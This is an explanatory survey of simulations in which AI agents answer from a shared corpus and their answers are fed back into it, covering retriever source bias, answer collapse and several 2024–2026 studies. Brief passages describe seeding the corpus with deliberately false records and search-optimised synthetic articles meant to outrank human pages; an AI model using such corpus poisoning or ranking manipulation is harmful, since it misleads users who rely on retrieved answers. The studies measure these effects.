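# Multi-generation simulations of AI agents reading and writing a shared corpus

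## What loop do these simulations study, and how is one built?

Many AI systems now answer questions by searching a collection of documents, often the web, and writing an answer from the results. People publish some of these answers as articles or posts, which search engines index and later systems find and use to write further answers. Multi-generation simulations reproduce this loop on a small scale. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word, answers questions from a collection of documents. The experimenters add its answers to the collection, and in the next round the same model, or another one, reads from the changed collection. The collection is called the *shared corpus*, or the *store* when it is small. One pass of reading, answering and writing back is a *round*, also called an "iteration", "step" or "generation".

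Researchers build such loops because nobody can run the real web twice, once with AI text and once without. The real web already contains AI-written text that agents can retrieve. For *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answering about a thousand questions. GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, classed 38.9% of the January 2026 pages and 42.7% of the June pages as wholly or partly AI-written. These figures are a poor guide to the web as a whole, because detectors err and most of the questions were requests for the best products, places or people of some kind. In January, the share for those questions was about twice the share for general advice (41.1% against 20.6%). *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) uses the term "epistemic recursion" for the web-scale loop, in which AI agents retrieve AI text and what they write from it goes back onto the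 web to be retrieved again.

### Answering from documents

The technique behind the loop is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program retrieves documents that bear on the question and places them in the model's prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) has a compact definition. For a question *q*, a retriever selects the top *k* documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ from a corpus, and a generator *G* produces the answer

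*a* = *G*(*q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ).

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper distinguishes parametric memory, which is held in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from non-parametric memory, which is held in documents. Its documents were the English Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

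One of their tests measured the effect of changing only the documents. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one trained model who held each post, first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then, with the model's weights unchanged, a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's copy, it got 12% and 4%.

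The model also draws on knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. The balance between this stored knowledge and the retrieved text matters a good deal once the documents contain errors.

The model reads perhaps five or ten documents out of millions, so its output depends heavily on the retriever, the component that picks them. Older retrievers match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a document by the question words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. Dense retrieval is meant to compare meanings. A neural network turns the question and every document into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and the retriever returns the documents whose embeddings have the largest dot product with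 the question's. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The useful passage says "villain", so it is hard to find by matching words, but a dense retriever can place it close to the question. On Natural Questions, their dense retriever put the answer somewhere in its top twenty passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one of their five question sets, in which people had written the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

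Some simulations add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the first hundred or so results. Others skip ranking and draw documents at random. When every document in a store concerns the same question, random draws keep the retriever's biases out of the experiment, so researchers can observe the model's own reading behaviour.

### Reading is not retraining

The better-known worry about AI text concerns training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which the data that one generation of models produces pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies far less. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language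 model from Meta, on a standard text dataset, had it predict a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and so on. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of it.

Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a die. If you roll it ten times without getting a 2, then reweight it to match those rolls, the chance of a 2 becomes zero, and no later roll can bring it back. In ten rolls, any given face doesn't come up about 16% of the time, and at least one of the six doesn't come up about 73% of the time.

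In most shared-corpus simulations, the model's weights stay fixed and only the documents it reads change. A new document can therefore alter answers as soon as a retriever returns it, without a training run. It can also alter them more sharply than retraining would, because an agent reads a handful of records while retraining averages over a whole corpus. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that this averaging removes the chance variation that drives their results. Damage from bad documents should also be easier to undo than damage from retraining, because removing those documents should restore the earlier answers, provided someone can identify them.

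In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) present retrieval as at least a rough, low-cost surrogate for repeated fine-tuning, which they could not afford. Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, explicitly decline to extend their findings to retraining. Their caution seems right. Both loops can lose variety by resampling their own output, but retraining passes that output through an entire training set, while retrieval puts a few pages of it in a prompt. A rate measured in one loop therefore has no obvious counterpart in the other.

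### The algorithm

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as a procedure, and most later designs are variations on it. In simplified form, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a set of questions and a starting corpus.
2. For each question, retrieve *k* documents.
3. Have a model generate one or more answers from them.
4. Rewrite each answer so that it can pass as a document.
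5. Admit some or all of the new documents to the corpus.
6. Measure the search results, the answers and the corpus.
7. Go back to step 2 with the changed corpus.

The choice of questions limits what an experiment can find out. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four public sets of factual questions with known answers, so they could score correctness. Druck and Smith asked 1,019 questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", which have no single right answer, so they tracked how far the answers agreed. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues invented a company, Baldrix Holdings, gave it an invented figure of 68.91M, and planted a false version that differs in one digit. No model can have met either number in training, and none is likely to guess the false one, so if a model states it, it came from the store.

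Two easily overlooked settings in retrieval and generation are how much the model reads and its temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. The model reads five documents per answer in *Spiral of Silence* and eight in the Baldrix experiment. In Wang and colleagues' design, it reads half of the store, so the amount grows with the store. The Baldrix experiment sets temperature to zero, so nearly all the variation between answers comes from which records the model happened to draw. Druck and Smith leave temperature at the default of 1.0, and their models give ten different answers to one question from the same pages.

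Rewriting matters because a chatbot's reply rarely looks like a web page. *Spiral of Silence* compiled more than forty telltale phrases, such as "As an AI language model", and deleted them from every reply. Druck and Smith went further and prompted the model to expand its answer into an online article without changing the content. They call the result *self-authored*, meaning that the same model generated it from its earlier answer to that question. The Baldrix experiment skips the rewriting and stores the answer unchanged as a record.

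The admission rule decides what happens to the older documents. Write *D*ᵢ for the corpus at round *i* and *S*ᵢ for the new documents. An *append-only* design sets

*D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∪ *S*ᵢ,

so that nothing ever leaves and old text can only become a smaller part of the whole. A *replacement* design also removes a set *R*ᵢ:

*D*ᵢ₊₁ = (*D*ᵢ \ *R*ᵢ) ∪ *S*ᵢ.

Druck and Smith ran both loops that replace documents and loops that only add them. In each round, Replace All swaps every source for a self-authored one, while Replace One swaps a single source. Search removes nothing, adds self-authored articles to a pool one at a time, and lets a search tool choose what the model reads. An experimenter can also add a gate at this step that admits only documents that pass some test. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) studies such gates, but it uses a system of equations for an archive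 that people and models both write to and does not run any language model through a loop.

All the designs described so far are *closed loops*, where a model's output in round five depends on what models wrote in rounds one to four. *Staged contamination* removes that dependence. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) starts with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and adds one of twenty pre-generated synthetic articles per question each round, so the AI share of the pool rises from zero to two thirds on a fixed schedule. A model answers the questions in every round, but its answers never enter the pool. The experimenters therefore know the exact AI share and can compare two retrievers on identical material. They cannot observe how errors compound over rounds, because no article depends on an earlier answer.

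The simulations also differ in which models write the documents. Druck and Smith use one model per simulation. Wang and colleagues have three models share a store, one each from an American, a Chinese and a French company, reasoning that different training gives them different starting views. *Spiral of Silence* uses five models, which together write 4,000 new documents per round. Its main experiment keeps the same five throughout, and a variant changes them over the rounds, moving from a model with half a billion weights up to GPT-3.5-Turbo and others of its time. All of these models are far weaker than current systems.

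Experimenters also have to decide how many rounds to run and how many times to repeat the simulation. *Spiral of Silence* runs for ten rounds, Wang and colleagues' simulation for sixty, and the Baldrix experiment for 150. Repetition matters at least as much as length, because each run's history depends on its *random seed*, the number that fixes its chance choices. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, a different set of streamers survived each time. A simulation often cost them five dollars or more per question, so they ran many questions once each, which shows how questions behave on average but very little about any single one. They also ran a control in which no self-authored documents entered the corpus, and the answers showed only ordinary sampling variation. Without such a control, a drift in the answers could come from the prompt or the scoring.

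### What the experimenters measure

The measures below recur throughout this literature. The examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of top results | Fraction of the top-ranked documents that people wrote | People wrote two of the top five results: 40% |
| Retrieval accuracy (Acc@*k*) | Fraction of questions for which at least one of the top *k* documents contains the correct answer | The answer appears in the top five for 150 of 200 questions: Acc@5 = 75% |
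| Exact match (EM) | Fraction of questions for which the model's answer contains the correct answer, word for word | The correct answer is "1871" and the model writes "It opened in 1871": a match |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in short word sequences between each text in a set and the others | Five copies of one sentence score 100, five sentences with no word in common score 0 |
| Same-answer rate | Fraction of pairs of answers that are paraphrases of each other | A judge compares ten pairs and finds nine paraphrases: 90% |
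| False share (*f*) | Fraction of the documents on a topic that assert a false value | 12 of 40 records give the wrong figure: *f* = 0.30 |
| Copy function γ(φ) | Probability that the model asserts a false value when a fraction φ of its retrieved documents assert one | Six of eight retrieved records are false, and the model repeats the falsehood in 20 of 40 such cases: γ(0.75) = 0.5 |

For the first of these, Yu and colleagues instead measure the AI share of the pool, of the top ten results, and of the documents that the answer cites. If 20 of 30 documents in the pool are synthetic, along with eight of the top ten and all four of the cited ones, the three rates are 67%, 80% and 100%. The ranking causes the change from the first rate to the second, and the model that answers causes the change from the second to the third.

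Exact match in this form can accept wrong answers. If the correct answer were 1871, "It opened in 1877, not 1871" would pass. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgement of whether a text supported the correct answer, and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.84 on their four question sets. The measure is therefore good enough for following a trend over ten rounds, but less reliable for differences of a point or two.

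Self-BLEU has a different weakness: it compares only wording, so two answers that recommend the same video game in different words count as diverse. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Texygen* to catch text generators that keep producing the same few sentences. BLEU scores how closely one text matches others word by word. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against the rest and averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites reports that Self-BLEU can fail to detect even the repetition it was designed to catch.

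The same-answer rate measures content more directly. Druck and Smith generate ten answers per round and have GPT-5.2 judge whether the answers match in ten of the 45 possible pairs. *Answer collapse* means that the repeated answers say essentially the same thing. For general advice questions, they count a round as collapsed only if the same-answer rate is 100%. For "best of" questions, every answer in the round must name exactly the same items, which requires less judgement from a model.

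To measure the false share of the records in the store, experimenters must know which records are false, which is one reason they use invented companies. The copy function describes how what a model writes depends on the records it retrieves. To measure it, experimenters must also log how many of the retrieved records were false at each step and what the model then wrote. They then pool the steps.

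### One question through three rounds

In an invented example, five people have each written a document about a lighthouse that opened in 1871. Four give the right year and one misprints it as 1877, so the share of documents with the wrong year starts at 1/5, or 0.20. In each round, the retriever returns three documents, one model writes two answers, and both answers are added to an append-only corpus. The example also assumes that the retriever tends to rank the model's pages above the human ones.

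| Round | The three documents | The two answers | Human share of top three | Exact match | Corpus afterwards | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human 1871, human 1871, human 1877 | 1871 and 1877 | 100% | 50% | 7 documents, 2 false | 0.29 |
| 2 | Model 1871, model 1877, human 1877 | 1877 and 1877 | 33% | 0% | 9 documents, 4 false | 0.44 |
| 3 | Model 1877, model 1877, model 1877 | 1877 and 1877 | 0% | 0% | 11 documents, 6 false | 0.55 |

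By the third round, Acc@3 for this question has also dropped to zero, because none of the retrieved pages contains "1871". All four correct human-written pages are still in the corpus, but the retriever no longer returns them.

If both answers in round 1 had said 1871 and the model had kept giving that answer, the false share would have fallen to 0.14, then 0.11, then 0.09, and exact match would have stayed perfect. The human share of the top three could still have fallen from 100% to 33% to 0%. Because human text can disappear from the top three while the answers stay correct, a simulation needs to track both accuracy and the human share.

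### From retraining to retrieval

The retraining studies came first. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues released an early version of their work on model collapse, and Alemohammad and colleagues described a similar decline, which they called Model Autophagy Disorder, in models that train on their own output without a steady supply of fresh real data. Later work qualified these warnings. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the usual remedy as keeping some of the human data while adding generated data, and studies models that train on one another's text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also uses retraining, and compares a single dominant model with a more varied population of models.

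In 2024, *Spiral of Silence*, by Chen and colleagues, moved the loop from models' weights to what they read. Its title comes from a 1974 theory by the communication researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann about people who keep their views to themselves for fear of isolation. In Chen and colleagues' version, human writers keep publishing, but search results stop showing their work. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave several models one shared store with random retrieval and tracked the distance between the models' answers.

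Most of the work that followed dates from 2026. Yu and colleagues published their staged experiment in February. Druck and Smith followed in August with 1,528 simulations, which made more than a million calls to commercial models from three companies. The Baldrix experiment appeared in September and used a smaller corpus of ten records about one invented company, few enough that Chen and colleagues could trace the source of every false record in a run.

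## Does AI-written text push human text out of the search results?

In the two main experiments on this question, most human text dropped out of the top results, while the answers stayed about as accurate as before. The cause is less clear. Some retrievers rank model-written text above human text with the same meaning, but the design of each experiment also explains a good part of its result.

### Ten rounds with five models

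Chen and colleagues ran the *Spiral of Silence* loop with ten retrieval set-ups. Four used a single retriever, either BM25 or one of three dense retrievers (Contriever, LLM-Embedder and BGE-Base). The other six added one of three rerankers to BM25 or BGE-Base. The questions came from the public datasets Natural Questions, WebQ, TriviaQA and PopQA.

Before the first search, each of the five models wrote a background document of about 100 words from memory for every question. These documents were added to a corpus that had held only human text. In each round, every model then read the top five search results and wrote another document, following a prompt to use both those results and its own knowledge.

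The rankings changed as soon as model-written documents entered the corpus. With just five per question, they took 81% to 86% of the top five places in BGE-Base's results, depending on the question set, and 20% to 58% in BM25's. Adding any of the rerankers to BM25 raised that share on every set. At first, the added documents mostly improved retrieval. On TriviaQA, BM25's top five included a correct answer for 62.5% of questions without them and 82% with them. BGE-Base got slightly worse on Natural Questions, falling from 77% to 73%.

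By round ten, people had written less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four question sets, averaged over the search methods. That figure depends on how fast the corpus grew. The models added five documents per question per round, so by round ten each question had fifty, enough to fill the top 50. If they had added only one per round, model text about that question could have taken at most ten of the fifty places, and the human share would have stayed at 80% or above. The finding is still strong, because nearly all of the fifty model documents must have outranked nearly all of the human corpus.

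### Why retrieval got worse and the answers did not

Retrieval accuracy in the top five fell by about a fifth from the first round to the last (21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA). The answers' exact-match scores barely changed, even though the models were reading worse sources.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the top five documents contained the correct answer, separately for questions the models got right and questions they got wrong. In the early rounds, a correctly answered question could have anywhere from one to five such documents, and many wrongly answered questions still had one or two. By round ten, almost all of the top five documents contained the correct answer when the models were right, and almost none did when they were wrong.

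An invented example shows why retrieval accuracy falls while exact match doesn't. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five search results include at least one correct document for all 60 of those questions and for 20 of the 40 it gets wrong. Retrieval accuracy is then 80% and exact match is 60%. Over the next rounds, the model's wrong answers to those 20 questions fill the top five and push out the last correct document, so retrieval accuracy drops to 60% while exact match stays at 60%. The model's right answers add more correct documents for the other 60 questions, but this doesn't raise retrieval accuracy because each question counts only once.

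The sorting also stabilized individual results. The answers to many questions switched between right and wrong from the first round to the second, but the switching rate fell below 1% in later rounds. The highest-ranked correct human-written document dropped in the rankings in both groups.

The fixed models probably also helped keep the answers steady. They were prompted to use their own knowledge, which did not change between rounds. But the loop made mistakes harder to catch. In round one, a person who doubted a wrong answer could often find a page near the top of the results that contradicted it. By round ten, that page was usually no longer there. Chen and colleagues saw the same displacement when they seeded the loop with deliberately false documents, and the two filters they tried slowed it but did not stop it.

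### Stronger models did not protect human text

The weakness of the five models could explain this result. Chen and colleagues' variant that introduced larger models in later rounds tests this explanation, but only with BM25 on Natural Questions and WebQ.

| Round | Models writing | Human share of top five, Natural Questions | Human share of top five, WebQ | Acc@20, Natural Questions | Exact match, Natural Questions |
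|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion weights | 77.7% | 87.0% | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion | 45.9% | 64.3% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 4 billion | 27.2% | 48.6% | 64.0% | 29.3% |
| 4 | Three models of 7 billion | 18.0% | 40.2% | 63.0% | 32.5% |
| 7 | The same three | 10.1% | 28.9% | 55.5% | 30.7% |
| 10 | GPT-3.5-Turbo and two models of 13 and 14 billion | 5.8% | 19.2% | 47.5% | 33.7% |

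Answers improved as better models were introduced, with exact match on WebQ rising from 35.5% to 44.2%. The largest gain came with the 7-billion-parameter models. Human text still disappeared from the search results, and did so fastest in the early rounds, when the smallest models were writing. The top five search results also became more repetitive, with Self-BLEU on Natural Questions rising from 27.5 to 78.2.

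BM25 did not consistently rank documents from more capable models higher either. At the end of the run on Natural Questions, documents from the smallest model held 12.5% of the top five places. Documents from Meta's LLaMA2-7b held 20.9%, while those from an Alibaba Qwen model of the same size held 1.1%, although both models had been writing for the same four rounds.

### A pool that is two thirds synthetic

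Yu and colleagues tested the same displacement with a newer model, GPT-5-nano, but added synthetic text in stages instead of running a loop. Their 1,000 questions came from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. In the scenario that imitates content farms, GPT-5-nano wrote each synthetic article by merging a random selection of the ten web pages for that question. Two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano acting as a reranker, then picked the top ten from the growing pool.

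| Round | Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In Yu and colleagues' table, the GPT-5-nano ranker's synthetic share is higher than BM25's at rounds 5 and 10 but slightly lower at round 20 (79.98% against 80.95%), although they write that it stays consistently higher. Synthetic articles therefore take over faster with the GPT-5-nano ranker, but their share is nearly the same with both rankers by round 20.

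Most of the 80% synthetic share in the top ten comes from the schedule for adding synthetic articles. By the last round, the pool for each question held twenty synthetic articles and ten web pages, so picking ten at random would already return about 67% synthetic text. BM25 returned about eight of the twenty articles and two of the ten pages, so a synthetic article was roughly twice as likely as a web page to reach the top ten.

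The experimenters also designed the articles to rank well. Their prompt told the model to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to work in distinctive keywords from the original pages, and BM25 gives distinctive words the most weight. This is a fair imitation of a content farm, but it can't show how ordinary model-written answers would rank. The ten web pages for each question were live Google results, so some of them may also have been AI-written. If so, the true AI share was higher in every round.

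Accuracy stayed stable because the synthetic articles that displaced web pages from the top ten were more likely to be right. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked every document against the reference answer and judged 66.8% of the synthetic articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the web pages. The articles probably did better because an article that merges several pages can pick up the answer from whichever page has it. Given this advantage, it is surprising that the answers did not improve more. One likely reason is that the articles added no new information, since everything in them came from the same ten pages or from the model's memory.

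The experiment is good evidence that well-made synthetic pages can displace their sources without visible loss of accuracy. Because the contamination was staged, the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would hold after several generations of copying. This scenario also doesn't cover AI pages that are worse than the ones they replace.

### Better answers or a biased retriever?

Model-written documents could rank high because they suit the question better, or because retrievers score their style higher. Chen and colleagues mention both possibilities without choosing between them.

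In both experiments the model documents had an advantage unrelated to style, because a model had written each one to answer the exact question that the retriever would later search for. A person's page about the lighthouse from the previous section may cover the architect, the keepers and the shipwrecks, and give the opening year once. A model asked "When did the lighthouse open?" writes a hundred words about the opening, and probably repeats the words of the question. Any decent retriever should rank the model's document higher.

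Tests for bias need to hold the content fixed, so researchers usually have a model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, put both versions in one corpus, and see which ranks higher. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported that dense retrievers tend to rank the rewrite first, which they called *source bias*. They argued that model-written text has ["more focused semantics with less noise"], which makes it easier to match to a query.

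Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran this test with 13 dense retrievers on 14 datasets. Their measure looks at who wrote each of the top five results and gives the higher places more weight:

Δ = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + *i*),

where *s*ᵢ is +1 if a person wrote the document at rank *i* and −1 if a model did. The result runs from −1 (all model text) to +1 (all human text). If model text holds the first two places and human text the next three, Δ is about −0.11.

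Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which are queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Their Δ was negative on every dataset (70 of 70 results), though mostly between 0 and −0.25. The other eight had no common tendency. One of them, BCE, ranked human text far higher on most datasets, with a Δ of +0.64 on one.

These figures make it unlikely that source bias was the main cause of the results in *Spiral of Silence*. BGE-Base was the single retriever that ranked the most model documents in the top five there, about four. In the matched test, which held content equal, a retriever from the same BGE family showed almost no preference. It scored between −0.15 and +0.06, and −0.08 on Natural Questions, which is less than the two-against-three example above. The model documents in *Spiral of Silence* probably ranked high mainly because they fit the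 questions better.

### Where source bias comes from

The five retrievers with the uniform bias had all been trained on labelled data such as MS MARCO. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared retrievers before and after that training. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the untrained version of Contriever put the human version of the right passage first for 27.7% of claims and the LLM rewrite first for 22.7%. The version trained on MS MARCO put the rewrite first more often, for 31.0% of claims compared with 24.0% for the human version.

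Huang and colleagues trained three retrievers on MS MARCO and found a shift toward model text in 34 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset. In the other eight, the retriever had already ranked model text higher, and training weakened that tendency. The exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's results follow the same pattern. Judging by the tables in both papers, training on MS MARCO moves retrievers toward a mild preference for model text, whether their initial preference for it is weaker or stronger than that. This differs slightly from the consistent push toward model text that both papers describe.

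By contrast, training a retriever on AI-written text can make it favor such text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from Natural Questions, it ranked the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the AI rewrite first for 14.6%. After training on Llama 2 rewrites of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. The bias could therefore grow if developers train future retrievers on web text that is increasingly AI-written. However, on Natural Questions, one of the four retrievers tested ranked AI text higher before any such training and human text higher after training on the rewrites.

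Huang and colleagues have an explanation for the effect of MS MARCO. During training, a retriever gets a query, a passage marked as relevant and some passages that are not, and learns to give the relevant one the higher score. Any feature that separates the two kinds of passage helps with this task, even one that has nothing to do with the query. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages are easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection, and their words are slightly rarer. Model rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. The learned score is then roughly a sum,

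score(*q*, *d*) ≈ match in meaning + credit for style,

and model-written text collects the second term.

Huang and colleagues tested this by changing only the irrelevant passages used in training. In one version, these were passages that people had marked as relevant to some other query, so the relevant and irrelevant passages had the same style. The average Δ was −0.02 in that version, compared with −0.11 when the irrelevant passages came only from the wider collection. The first version also retrieved less accurately. Huang and colleagues accept that changing the passages alters other things too, such as how hard the relevant and irrelevant ones are to tell apart, and they call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

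### The argument about predictable text

An older explanation is that retrievers favour model-written text because it usually has lower perplexity than human text, meaning that a language model can predict it more easily. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlations between perplexity and relevance score were stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. The estimated causal effect of perplexity on relevance score was negative for 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and significantly so for ten.

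That estimate assumes that perplexity explains the entire gap in relevance scores between the human and model versions, since it divides that gap by the difference in their perplexity. The versions also differ in vocabulary and often in length, and either could affect the score.

For each query, Xion and Nejdl compared the human passage with its rewrite. If predictability drove the ranking, the passage that was more predictable to the retriever's own network should have received the higher relevance score much more than half the time. It did so about half the time or less. For Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42% before training on MS MARCO and 46% after.

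The two findings can both be true because the temperature experiment compares averages over many documents, which can line up closely even when the effect on any one document is tiny. Huang and colleagues measured the link between predictability and scores over 57.6 million query-document pairs and found correlations between −0.02 and −0.03. Correlations that small account for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores, so predictability is at most a small part of source bias.

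### Word matching, language-model rankers and dates

BM25 has no training from which to learn a taste for style, but it still treats the two kinds of text differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that BM25 ranks human documents above rewrites on all eight of their rewritten datasets when people write the queries. They trace this to vocabulary. For a simpler word-matching method called query likelihood, they prove that the average score of a collection has an upper bound of

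−KL(*P*_Q ‖ *P*_D) + a constant,

where *P*_Q and *P*_D are the word frequencies of the queries and the documents, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The bound is highest when the frequencies match, and people's queries resemble people's documents.

When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the advantage of human text shrank on every dataset. On ANTIQUE, a set of forum questions, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.37 to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and on three of the eight datasets it became slightly negative. AI agents often write their own search queries, but the *Spiral of Silence* loop searched with the original questions from its datasets. This gave human text an advantage under BM25 that an agent's queries might have removed.

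The evidence of source bias is weaker for rankers that are themselves language models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for rewritten text in a language-model ranker or in a model that judged relevance. The GPT-5-nano ranker used by Yu and colleagues admitted the search-optimised articles but excluded nearly all of the deliberately false ones, so it was not favouring text simply because a model had written it. An explicit authorship label, which web pages rarely carry, can even favour human text. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, models that were told who had written each source could lean toward the human-written ones when attributing their answers.

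Web pages often carry a date, which can affect their ranking. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) changed only the timestamps on passages and had seven language models rerank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up. The average publication year of the top ten moved forward by as much as 4.8 years, and single passages moved by up to 95 places. The effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. A recent date helps a page regardless of who wrote it, but where most new pages are AI-written, the pages that lose places will mostly be older human-written ones.

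## Do the answers become the same?

The factual questions in the last section have one right answer, so identical replies can all be correct. A question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" has many defensible answers, and web pages about it disagree. When a model reads its own earlier answers to such a question, its new answers usually become the same within a few rounds. The simulations provide good evidence that this happens but less clear evidence of why. The cause affects whether it would also happen outside a simulation.

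Most of the evidence comes from *RAG Collapse*, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations for the paper, and 1,216 (79.6%) ended in answer collapse. Both work for Graphite, a marketing agency. According to *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own version of the paper, Druck is the company's Chief AI Officer and Smith is its founder and chief executive, who also teaches courses on getting pages into search results and AI answers. Graphite therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that published pages can steer what chatbots recommend. Some of the questions also came from its own tool for tracking prompts. However, the raw data are public, and several choices of format made collapse less likely.

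### How the Twitch answers converged

In the Twitch example, GPT-5.2 started with six web pages and wrote ten answers. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. This was a Replace One run, so in each round an article based on one randomly picked answer replaced one original page.

By round five, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. Every answer now included xQc, and none included Ninja, who had appeared often at the start. The list didn't change for the rest of the run.

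The random pick explains why xQc could go either way. Half of the first answers mentioned him, so an article based on one of them had an even chance of including him. Once an article includes a streamer, the next ten answers are more likely to do so too, and the next article comes from one of those. An article that leaves the streamer out pushes the other way. (The next section looks at which items tend to drop out.)

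### Three designs

Replace All, Replace One and Search each start from real pages. These are pages that ChatGPT had cited for the question or, for Claude and Gemini, pages that Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model gets its sources in random order and without web addresses.

Replace All lasts ten rounds, and from the second round on the model reads only its own work. Replace One lasts twenty rounds, and the original pages are all gone by round ten. Search lasts up to thirty rounds, and in each one the search tool returns the ten most relevant chunks of text. If the pool begins with ten pages, the model's own articles make up about three quarters of it by the last round.

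Druck and Smith call Search their most realistic design, since the other two guarantee that the model reads its own articles. In Search, an article has to outrank the original pages to be read. The search tool returned self-authored text more often than its share of the pool would predict. This fits the explanation in the last section, because a model wrote each article to answer the same question that the tool searches for.

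None of the designs adds new human pages. Druck and Smith left them out because including them would have meant choosing how many arrive, how good they are and how often the search tool finds them. When Graphite's results came out in June, Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cautioned that a simulation doesn't prove that real AI search is already collapsing.

### How often the answers collapsed

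The definition of collapse is stricter for "best of" questions, where one extra streamer in one answer is enough to rule it out. For advice questions, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", the judge compares only some pairs of answers. If nine answers agreed and the tenth differed, a random sample of ten pairs would leave out the tenth answer about 8% of the time. This error is small, but the judge could add a larger one by counting answers as paraphrases too readily.

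The table gives the share of questions that met the definition in round one, before any self-authored article, and in the last round.

| Design | Model | "Best of" questions | Start → end | Advice questions | Start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% → 88.1% | 57 | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% → 88.1% | 57 | 21.1% → 94.7% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% → 91.7% | 45 | 11.1% → 97.8% |
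| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3% → 80.0% | 45 | 6.7% → 68.9% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0% → 77.2% | 57 | 31.6% → 75.4% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0% → 73.9% | 102 | 7.8% → 83.3% |

The overall collapse rate of 79.6% combines very different runs. About 88% of the Replace runs collapsed, compared with about 75% of the Search runs. The Search figure is more useful because the original pages were still available in those runs.

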